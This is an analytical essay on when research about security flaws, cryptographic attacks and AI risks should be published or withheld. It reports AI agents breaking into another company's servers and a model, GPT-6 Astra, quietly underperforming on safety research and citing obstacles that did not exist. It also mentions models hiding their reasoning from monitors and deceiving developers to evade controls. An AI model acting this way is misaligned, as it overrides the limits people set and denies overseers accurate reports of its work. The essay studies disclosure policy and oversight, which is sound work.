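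Half of the closed reports took 42 days or less, but the time depended heavily on the vendor. The volunteers behind FreeType, a font-rendering library, closed four reports within four days each. The Linux kernel maintainers took between 7 and 31 days. Vendors closed 54 reports on time, 15 of them between day 70 and day 90, which suggests that some were working to the deadline. Batch releases could explain part of this, since Samsung and Adobe each closed several reports on a single day.

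Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and Google had left two of them open for 231 days. Under the policy, Project Zero publishes the details of such flaws at the deadline, even though this embarrasses its employer. A laboratory that reviewed its own results would face the same conflict of interest, which would have less influence under a fixed date than under case-by-case judgement.

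The figures probably make the vendors look better than they are, because a vendor can close a report by deciding that the software works as intended or that it won't fix the flaw. A finished patch also protects nobody until it reaches a device, and for 46 of the 57 closed reports the list doesn't give the date when a patch first reached one.

The list also can't show how fast vendors would have worked without a deadline, which matters for judging whether the policy does more good than harm. Vendors fixed nine flaws on time for every one they didn't. Let *h* be the average harm from publishing an unpatched flaw and *s* the average harm prevented when the deadline makes a vendor hurry. If the deadline sped up every on-time fix, the policy does more good than harm as long as *h* is less than 9*s*. If it sped up only a third of them, *h* has to be less than 3*s*.

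### Announcing a flaw before describing it

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The purpose is to shorten the time between a fix and its arrival on people's devices. A company that builds a product from other people's software can see that a fix is coming and plan for it.

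Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial. An announcement puts pressure on the vendor from the first week, but it also gives attackers a hint, whose value depends on the product. Attackers learn little from hearing that Windows has a flaw somewhere, whereas a flaw in a small library that only reads one image format leaves them much less code to search. The hint also loses its value within months, when a patch or full publication follows. An announcement without a closing date could be useful to attackers for much longer.

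### What changes when AI finds the flaws

AI systems can find flaws faster than vendors can repair them. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, joined the 2025 trial for its own reports, so the same 90-day deadline applies to them. But each flaw has its own deadline, while a vendor's engineers must divide their time among all of them. On 25 August 2026, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image software, and ten were still open ten weeks later. Whether or not AI found them, a model that finds flaws in bulk would create the same backlog.

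Giving vendors more time to fix large batches of flaws would reward those that ship the worst software. It may be better for the finder to send the most dangerous flaws first and include a tested patch with each one, since models that find flaws can often help repair them.

Under Project Glasswing, organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so nobody outside has to report the flaws or wait for an answer. But this also means that no outside finder sets a deadline. A company can put off an expensive repair without its customers knowing that one is needed.

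AI also makes it more likely that someone else will soon find the same flaw, which is a reason for shorter deadlines. Withholding a paper achieves little if anyone can buy access to the model that produced the result and ask it the same question. A company that withholds an AI-made result therefore also has to restrict what its models will help with.

### HAWK, a scheme that nobody was using

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the cryptography on the internet. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore been choosing post-quantum methods, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. HAWK was a candidate for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from its stated source.

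Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened the signature scheme HAWK. According to PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), they recovered keys that could sign messages in the owner's place from two public test keys for a small version of the scheme, within a few hours on one server. PostQuantum later reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's publication.

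This result was easy to publish because no product relied on HAWK, so *H* in the cost-benefit rule was close to zero. The benefit was large, since NIST could drop the scheme before anyone built it into a browser or a passport. Secrecy would have let a weak candidate go forward. Nobody needed time to install a patch, so there was no reason to delay publication.

Other people could also check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that when an attack runs in a few hours, its finders can share the code so that anyone can test whether it recovers keys. The second result Anthropic published that day was harder to verify. It improved on the best known attack against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the attack would need about 10³¹ chosen messages, so nobody can run it to test it. Computer-checked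 proofs help in such cases, but Green warns that an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

The remaining worry was that the same ideas might work against cryptography that people do use. Anthropic found no effect on production systems, and a laboratory should make that check before it publishes. Withholding the HAWK attack for longer would have gained little, because another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, independently attacked the scheme by a different mathematical route.

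### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic was more cautious with its next set of results, although they too left current systems safe. On 30 November it published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The main paper describes a method for quantum computers that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Before publication, the company showed drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers. On the day the papers came out, more than 20 cryptographers issued a statement as the Cryptography Incident Review Group. They concluded that the method fell far short of compromising the standards and advised everyone to keep adopting them.

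Rumours spread during the quiet period. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, traces them from 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic discoveries. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of its title. He had not mixed in random characters, so people could test guesses against the hash, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title.

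The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the secrecy a failed attempt at responsible disclosure that had caused needless panic. The rumours also misled people about what to do. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, read them as a sign that the world would move away from lattice methods, but the cryptographers later recommended the opposite. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on breathless commentators and wishes everyone had waited for the papers.

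Under a doubt standard, Anthropic could not have withheld these papers for long, because nobody has a quantum computer that could use the method, and the method doesn't work well on practical keys. But the company had to test whether the method extended to practical keys before it could be confident of that, and outside experts could catch what its own staff had missed. A hold of a few weeks for testing and outside review seems reasonable. Announcing the hold and its end date might have reduced rumours, though it would also have invited guesses.

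The review group also asked AI laboratories to publish their failed attacks, stating what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Disclosing these results by default is useful because defenders learn what they can rely on and attackers gain no method. However, the disclosures can expose a flaw that a laboratory is withholding. If it reports that nine of the ten most common systems resisted, the omission reveals which system to examine.

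### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

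Three US agencies had already announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. A British official confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery. The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

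The two companies have not disclosed the affected algorithms, the methods they used or the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop similar attacks. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, though they originally expected the move to take several years.

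Defensive measures are bound to reveal some information, because attackers can usually learn from a warning specific enough for defenders to act on. The NSA published a list of methods for operators to find and remove, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. None had been approved for those operators' networks, and the agency did not claim that anyone had broken them. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, one widely used method. Outsiders will read such moves as clues, rightly or wrongly.

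#### The request to suspend research

The NSA also tried to influence the companies' future research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, cites a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a narrower request that the companies limit such work to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing this research.

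*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution about publishing research but not about doing it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust modern methods because experts have spent decades attacking them in the open. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She thinks careful disclosure gives defenders time to respond, while slower research would leave them unaware of weaknesses that an adversary may still find. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the companies that quoted her the next day have their own reasons to want to continue their work.

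The lattice papers support her case. Three of the four raised Anthropic's confidence in a family of methods known as unstructured lattices. A pause would also have delayed those findings, which are useful while the world is choosing replacements.

But her argument is weaker if the two companies' unreleased models can find things that nobody else's can. A pause would then prevent anyone from making some discoveries for as long as the companies' lead lasted. Each new discovery is also another secret to guard, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that someone will steal these discoveries from the laboratories. The narrower request might reduce that risk without stopping the work. It would also give one agency early knowledge of every weakness and a say in who else hears about it.

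#### Grounds for withholding, item by item

The most important difference between HAWK and the December findings is that people rely on the cryptography affected by the December findings. Depending on the attack, someone could read private messages or pose as a trusted sender. An official could identify and describe this damage. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying the software model where no good fix exists. Cryptography is a middle case because a fix exists but takes years to install.

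Under a disclosure default, the companies would still need a separate reason for each thing they withheld. The table shows one way to apply the default, using only information they have made public.

| Item | Value to defenders | Value to attackers | Decision under a doubt standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| That weaknesses exist | A reason to replace old methods now | A sign that searching may pay off | Publish, as the companies did |
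| The affected algorithms | Shows what to replace first | Narrows the search | Withhold briefly, and tell the most exposed defenders in private |
| The method | Lets outsiders check it and test related systems | Saves them the discovery | Withhold for now |
| The dates of discovery | Helps estimate how soon others will get there | Probably small | Publish, unless the companies give a reason |

The case for keeping the dates secret is the weakest. They might help a rival judge how hard the discovery was, but they would also let the public check how promptly the companies went to the government. The companies have not stated a security reason for withholding them.

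#### The doubt that remains

The case for withholding the method is strong but not conclusive. The agencies' assurance that there is no immediate threat can support either publishing or withholding. If an attack would cost more than anyone can afford, publishing the method does less harm. But published methods tend to improve, and the attack could become affordable once thousands of people work on it.

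Secrecy also might not work. Two companies found weaknesses independently. They did not say whether these were the same ones, but if they were, a third laboratory could probably find them too. If others needed a year on average, with the same chance of success each month, there would be about a 43% chance that somebody had the method by the end of June 2027, and a 98% chance by the end of 2030. If they needed five years on average, the chances would be 11% and 56%. Withholding the method for half a year looks worthwhile on either assumption, but withholding it for four years is much less likely to be.

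Almost no outsiders can test any of this. The British confirmation shows that the discovery is real, but not how long it needs to stay secret. The review group that examined the lattice papers could judge that if the companies showed its members the December findings under the same terms.

#### Who answers for the decision

The two companies that made the announcement named no one as responsible. It is also unclear who made the final decision after the "close consultation" with the government. The order on classified information generally doesn't cover research that a company pays for and controls itself, which may be why the NSA reportedly asked for a suspension rather than imposing one. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse, and the public then can't tell whether the company or the government made the decision.

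The NSA is also in an awkward position, because it protects American networks but could use a secret weakness to collect foreign communications. In this case it publicly urged people to abandon old methods faster, which would make such a weakness less useful to it. Outsiders can't see what it advised the companies to keep back.

Under the full rule, one named person at each company would sign a reason for each item withheld and record any official request that influenced the decision. The companies could publish a hash of that record and of the papers, this time with random characters mixed in so that nobody could work back from the hash to the contents. When the companies released the documents, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the companies had not changed them.

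#### What should end the secrecy

When to publish an ordinary software flaw depends on when it is patched. For a weakness in cryptography, the equivalent would be when the affected systems have moved to new methods, but waiting for all of them would take far too long. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to replace the way their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Many private systems have no deadline.

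The end of June 2027 is a better date, because the companies aim to have moved their systems by then and others will have had more than six months' warning. The companies could commit now to naming the affected algorithms by that date, or sooner if attackers start using the weaknesses or another laboratory publishes them. The person responsible could decide separately on that date whether to publish the method, and would have to justify the decision afresh with evidence about how many systems are still exposed.

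Some danger remains even after systems move to new cryptographic methods. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and nobody can retroactively protect a message that someone has copied. Publishing an attack on a signature scheme does little harm once systems stop accepting its signatures, but publishing an attack on encryption could expose years of old correspondence even after everyone has switched. The person deciding whether to publish would then have to weigh how long those messages stay sensitive against the growing chance that a hostile government has found the attack on its own.

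## What the rule would change at AI laboratories

A disclosure default would affect AI companies and university researchers differently. An AI company's most dangerous results are mostly about its own models, whereas security researchers usually find flaws in somebody else's product. Because the company sells those models, withholding a result often protects its business as well as the public. University researchers study the same models with less access and stronger reasons to publish.

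### GPT-2 and the policies that followed

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It promised to discuss the policy again in six months. In November it released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse. This gave some support to critics who had accused the company of exaggerating, but nine months of watching weaker versions didn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

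OpenAI gave a safety reason for the restriction and lifted it when the reason looked weak. But it didn't state in advance what evidence would make it release or withhold the next version, so outsiders couldn't hold it to that reason.

After the 2019 review exercise, Leibowicz and colleagues polled 20 AI researchers and found that they disagreed about how open the field should be. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others wanted to share results within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards. The poll was unscientific, and it is too small and too old to show what researchers think now.

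The Partnership on AI later published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. They include looking for harmful consequences earlier in a project and commending researchers who identify them. The Partnership also says a laboratory can postpone a release by announcing a fixed date, waiting for an event such as another group nearing the same result, or promising to reconsider at set intervals. Of these, only a fixed date makes disclosure the default.

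The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default (MIRI, 2018). It would release them only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because release would have a specific benefit for safety.

One of MIRI's main arguments for keeping research private was that it helped researchers think. MIRI was looking for basic insights into alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and such insights might also help someone build more powerful AI. Researchers who expected to publish shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. They also felt less pressure to justify half-finished ideas to outsiders.

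The evidence for this is the researchers' own reports, but the effect is plausible. The effect is a better reason for privacy during the research than for secrecy afterwards. A laboratory with a disclosure default could get much of the benefit by letting staff share ideas internally and starting the disclosure period only when a project produces a finished result, though some people might still hold back if they knew that publication would follow.

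MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, and thought other people might waste time rediscovering its results. Outsiders can't check whether secrecy made the research faster, because they can't see the research.

### What companies publish and withhold now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) already contains parts of the rule. Under the policy, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It aims to minimise redactions, discloses that each one exists and tries to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level". The policy lists public safety and intellectual property as separate grounds for redaction, which makes it possible to tell a safety redaction from a commercial one. But the list is open-ended, and the policy sets no doubt standard.

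Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. At least 200 employees get the unredacted version, so quite a few people could notice a misleading redaction. The company commits to a full outside review if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees nearly everything and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

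Some outside reviews have taken place without that trigger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. It has also evaluated OpenAI's models. Sato, writing for METR in an online comment, said it had redacted its evaluation of GPT-5 to remove details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. According to METR, none of the redacted material affected its conclusions.

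Such reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that companies could drop out without anyone announcing it, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually candid, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed if no company had been free to withdraw.

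OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask the assessors for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit serves the same purpose as the US classification order's ban on classifying information to spare an organisation embarrassment.

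#### Delays for competitive reasons

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules to protect Google's position in the market. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the report, "strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months, and researchers often have to convince several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies modern language models.

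DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers altogether. According to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it held back work that made Google's models look weak or that examined weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company sometimes blocked papers on flaws in other firms' systems to avoid appearing hostile.

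These accounts come from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). If they are accurate, DeepMind withheld research for commercial reasons. A six-month embargo is at least temporary, and a company may reasonably want a head start on its own invention. Blocking a paper on a rival's flaw is harder to defend, because the flaw isn't DeepMind's trade secret and, if it is dangerous, coordinated disclosure would get it fixed.

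Secrecy may also lead staff to leave a laboratory. DeepMind began losing more researchers to rivals at about the time it tightened its publication rules, according to data from the research firm Zeki (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But 39% of the people who left in the previous year went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep model designs secret, so a wish to publish probably explains only some of the departures.

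#### Unwelcome findings

OpenAI faces a similar accusation about its economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four people claimed that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy. They linked this to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

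Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who left, complained in a parting message that the team was moving away from real research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on "hard subjects". Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes him as saying that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcome because it puts AI into the world. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had left in October 2024, saying it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

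Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether managers suppressed sound findings or turned down weak papers. A written reason for each refusal would help settle the question. In any case, a forecast of job losses doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so a company that withheld one could not plausibly cite safety.

Specific safety reasons for withholding are easier to document in a few prominent cases, such as GPT-2, the limited release of Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, because the company publicly described a kind of misuse it feared. When a company withholds an ordinary research paper, the public usually sees neither the paper nor the reason.

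### Legal duties in California and Europe

California turned part of the rule into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law also applies a simple test of added harm. Information that a model gives out doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

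A developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 therefore makes disclosure the default for these documents. Unlike the US classification rules, it also requires the developer to give a written reason for any redactions when it publishes them. But it has no doubt standard, doesn't make a named person responsible, and sets no date for releasing the redacted text. A company can redact a trade secret on the same terms as instructions for a weapon. The law doesn't assign anyone to compare the redacted documents with the originals, though the five-year rule would make a later comparison possible.

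The law doesn't cover research papers, so a company can shelve one without telling anybody. Companies send California's emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use only internally. Late amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

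Martinez also points out in a law review that companies can redact only the documents they publish, and that AI developers often hold information under confidentiality agreements with other firms. The law may put their duty to disclose in conflict with their duty of confidentiality.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on regulators. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office nearly unredacted reports on their models. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The public may learn less than in California, but officials can see what the company removed.

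### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had argued for keeping AI systems open to inspection. Korbak wanted METR to have enough access to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models that hide their written reasoning from the people monitoring them.

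A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, details both accounts. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. The company dismissed them a week later.

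OpenAI's research leaders say the three safety researchers the company fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they add that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal, which the company had not approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals.

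The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to his communication with METR, although he was the main technical contact between the two. Balesni said he had permission to talk to the outside researcher and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

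The public evidence can't settle who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company but accepts that it could have good reasons it can't easily publish.

As the employer, OpenAI wrote the policy, decided which information was sensitive, investigated the suspected breach and chose the penalty. An employee who sees this learns that sharing too much can end a career, and has no comparable reason to fear sharing too little. Officials who handle classified documents face the same imbalance. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement.

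Having one employee sign each decision to withhold would do little good if managers could dismiss that person without a written reason. Anyone who challenges the decision needs protection too. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

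A disclosure default would have required OpenAI to record who decided that METR could not see something, and why, and to give staff a way to challenge the decision. It would not have given the three researchers a right to share secret designs, because it governs only what the organisation publishes. In their letter, the researchers made a more modest request, for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI's policies were already clear, publishing the relevant parts should be a small burden.

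### Four results under the full rule

No AI laboratory appears to have adopted the full rule, so the effects described here are predictions. The table shows what a laboratory could reasonably publish and withhold in four cases.

| Result | Publish by default | Withhold if a named person justifies it | What should end the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | The score from every run and an outline of the method | Questions and answers that would help an attacker | The laboratory retires the test, or a review finds the answers harmless |
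| A way of defeating safeguards | The kind of attack and the models it affects | Working prompts or code | A fix, or a fixed deadline |
| A more efficient training method | The size of the saving | The method itself | A fixed date, unless new evidence shows a specific danger |
| Evidence of misaligned behaviour | What the model did, how often and in what setting | Details that would help someone evade monitoring | The company replaces the monitoring system |

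#### A dangerous-capability test score

Suppose a test shows that a model gives beginners substantial help with making a biological weapon. An academic who ran the test would probably publish the score and keep the questions private, partly so that nobody could train a model on the answers. If a company employee ran it, a summary of the result would probably appear when the company released the model, because SB 53 requires this of large developers. If the company used the model only internally, the public might never see the score.

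The rule would make the most difference for these internal models. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, so a company would struggle to explain what harm publishing the score would do, beyond perhaps making the model a more attractive target for thieves. Once models are public, attackers can use a high score to choose which one to try. A company worried about that should restrict the model, since attackers can also learn what it can do by using it.

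Companies would most likely get around the rule by choosing which tests to run and which results to publish. If a model's true ability is exactly at a threshold, each test run has about a 50% chance of scoring below it, and four independent runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one score below it. A company that publishes only the run it prefers can truthfully claim to disclose scores by default, so the rule has to cover every run. A company could also avoid the test altogether. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks for assessing risk.

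#### A way of defeating safeguards

An academic who finds a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals would probably tell the company, wait a few weeks and publish a paper without the most harmful examples. A company employee who found the same prompt would report it internally, and engineers would try to block it. The company would probably publish little about it, particularly if the prompt also worked on a rival's model.

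Under the rule, both would tell every affected company and follow a schedule like the one for software flaws. That schedule is harder to meet when several companies share a flaw. In 2026, vendors met Project Zero's deadline 86% of the time. If four companies each had an 86% chance of fixing the problem within 90 days, and worked independently, there would be only a 55% chance that all four did. Safeguards may also be harder to repair than ordinary software, since similar prompts can still work after one is blocked.

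No company can push a fix to every copy of a model that anyone can download. The person withholding the prompt therefore couldn't justify secrecy by waiting for a fix, and would have to show that secrecy was still slowing attackers down.

The academic may be tempted to publish early to meet a conference deadline, or to stay silent for fear of losing access to the company's models. The company can defeat the rule more simply when its own employee finds the flaw, because no outsider knows that the countdown to disclosure should have started.

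#### A more efficient training method

Suppose a team finds a way to train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing power. An academic would probably publish the method quickly, with code, because it could establish their career, while a company would probably keep it as a trade secret. At DeepMind, if the reports are right, even a paper that managers approved could wait six months to be published.

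The danger is indirect but could be large. Publication would help every developer, including those with poor safeguards, and nobody could take the method back. Publication would also weaken rules based on computing power. A developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations while using only 2.5 × 10²⁵, and SB 53 would not apply.

A doubt standard works badly here because the academic could not name an attacker or describe a particular attack. There would be significant doubt about the need to withhold the method, so the rule would favour publishing it. Publishing might be wrong if the method let many more people acquire very dangerous abilities. A better rule would lower the threshold for withholding as the possible harm rises, and include a short hold in which outside experts estimate what the method would let people build.

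At a company, the rule would probably change only the paperwork. The company would have to record that its reason for secrecy was commercial, but it could go on withholding the method. Publishing the size of the saving would still be useful, because regulators would learn that their thresholds were out of date. But rivals would also learn that a large saving was possible, so the company would have a strong reason to tell regulators in confidence or not at all. Among academics, the danger is that if several groups decide separately whether to publish, the result will come out if even one of them wants to be first.

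#### Evidence of misaligned behaviour

In August 2026 OpenAI began receiving complaints that its model GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing less than people asked when they used it for safety research. In the company's tests, described by Inc. Russia, the model met 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety scenarios, compared with 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. In some cases it cited obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI found that its training may have rewarded hidden refusals, and that one of its grading tools scored them higher than open ones. It found no evidence of deliberate sabotage to deceive users.

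An academic who noticed such behaviour would probably publish it, since it would make an interesting paper and add little danger. But the academic could test only released models and would lack the training records needed to explain the cause. A company employee has those records but needs the company's permission to publish. Companies do sometimes publish this kind of evidence, as when Anthropic (2026) released a public version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work.

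Under the rule, AI laboratories would be expected to disclose dangerous research results by a set date, rather than choosing whether to disclose them. California's SB 53 already requires developers to tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't request these reports and will get only anonymised totals once a year. Under the rule, a company would publish what the model did and withhold only details such as how its monitoring works, which could help someone evade it.

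Fear of embarrassment could easily lead a company to evade the rule. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident caused widespread alarm, and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned days later. A company that expects such a reaction has an incentive to classify the next incident as a minor bug. Its staff may go along with that. Korbak said after the dismissals that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. A manager's signature wouldn't help much unless someone outside the company could also see the list of incidents.

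### Would the rule speed up dangerous AI?

One objection is that a field that publishes by default will reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and this could apply even to safety research. MIRI thought it very hard to know in advance whether a new insight about alignment would resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation and doesn't make computers any faster, or probability theory, which became central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. It therefore favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

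If people can't tell whether a result is too dangerous to publish, a few months of study won't help them, and the default will decide almost every case. Withholding everything would keep useful safety ideas from the companies that build AI. MIRI itself accepted that the danger of publishing matters less if advanced AI is close, because a theoretical insight would have little time to affect its development. Companies have since built far more capable systems, largely by extending methods that existed in 2018. That weakens the case for keeping alignment theory secret, but not the case for withholding a training method that a laboratory could soon use.

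Companies would also disclose few training methods under the rule, because they could still claim them as trade secrets. Most of the new disclosures would be test scores, safeguard failures and reports of misbehaviour, and some of these could slow development. After METR's report and the resignation that followed, both Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing the most advanced AI research. This episode shows that publishing a result about AI doesn't always speed AI up, though one case can't show that disclosure usually slows it.

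The objection is strongest for academics who have a method that makes powerful models much cheaper. Most of them would publish even without the rule, so the rule might not make things worse, but it would give them a principle to cite. A laboratory or university should exclude such methods from the plain doubt standard.

### Trade secrets with a safety label

The other main objection is that companies would describe trade secrets as safety secrets. The Partnership on AI warned of overly restrictive release policies that protect intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". A rule that accepted only safety reasons for withholding results would encourage this, because companies would have to either publish their trade secrets or mislabel them.

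A rule that also accepts openly commercial reasons for withholding results, as SB 53 and Anthropic's policy both do, removes much of the temptation to present commercial secrecy as a safety measure. A company might still prefer the safety label because it sounds better. The drawback of such a rule is that companies can keep a great deal secret without breaking it, but the public at least learns how much of the secrecy is about safety.

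Some information is both commercially sensitive and dangerous to release. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share certain categories of information, including model architectures, because of a high risk of leaks. METR doesn't sell AI models, so it isn't a competitor, but a leak could help Anthropic's rivals as well as people with dangerous intentions. Anthropic could clarify its reason by stating which of these two risks would be enough on its own to justify withholding the information.

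Outsiders can check labels by sampling. Suppose a company labels 40 redactions as safety measures, but 10 of them protect trade secrets instead. A reviewer who picks 10 of the 40 at random and compares them with the originals has about a 96% chance of including at least one false label. To recognise it, the reviewer must understand both the technology and the market.

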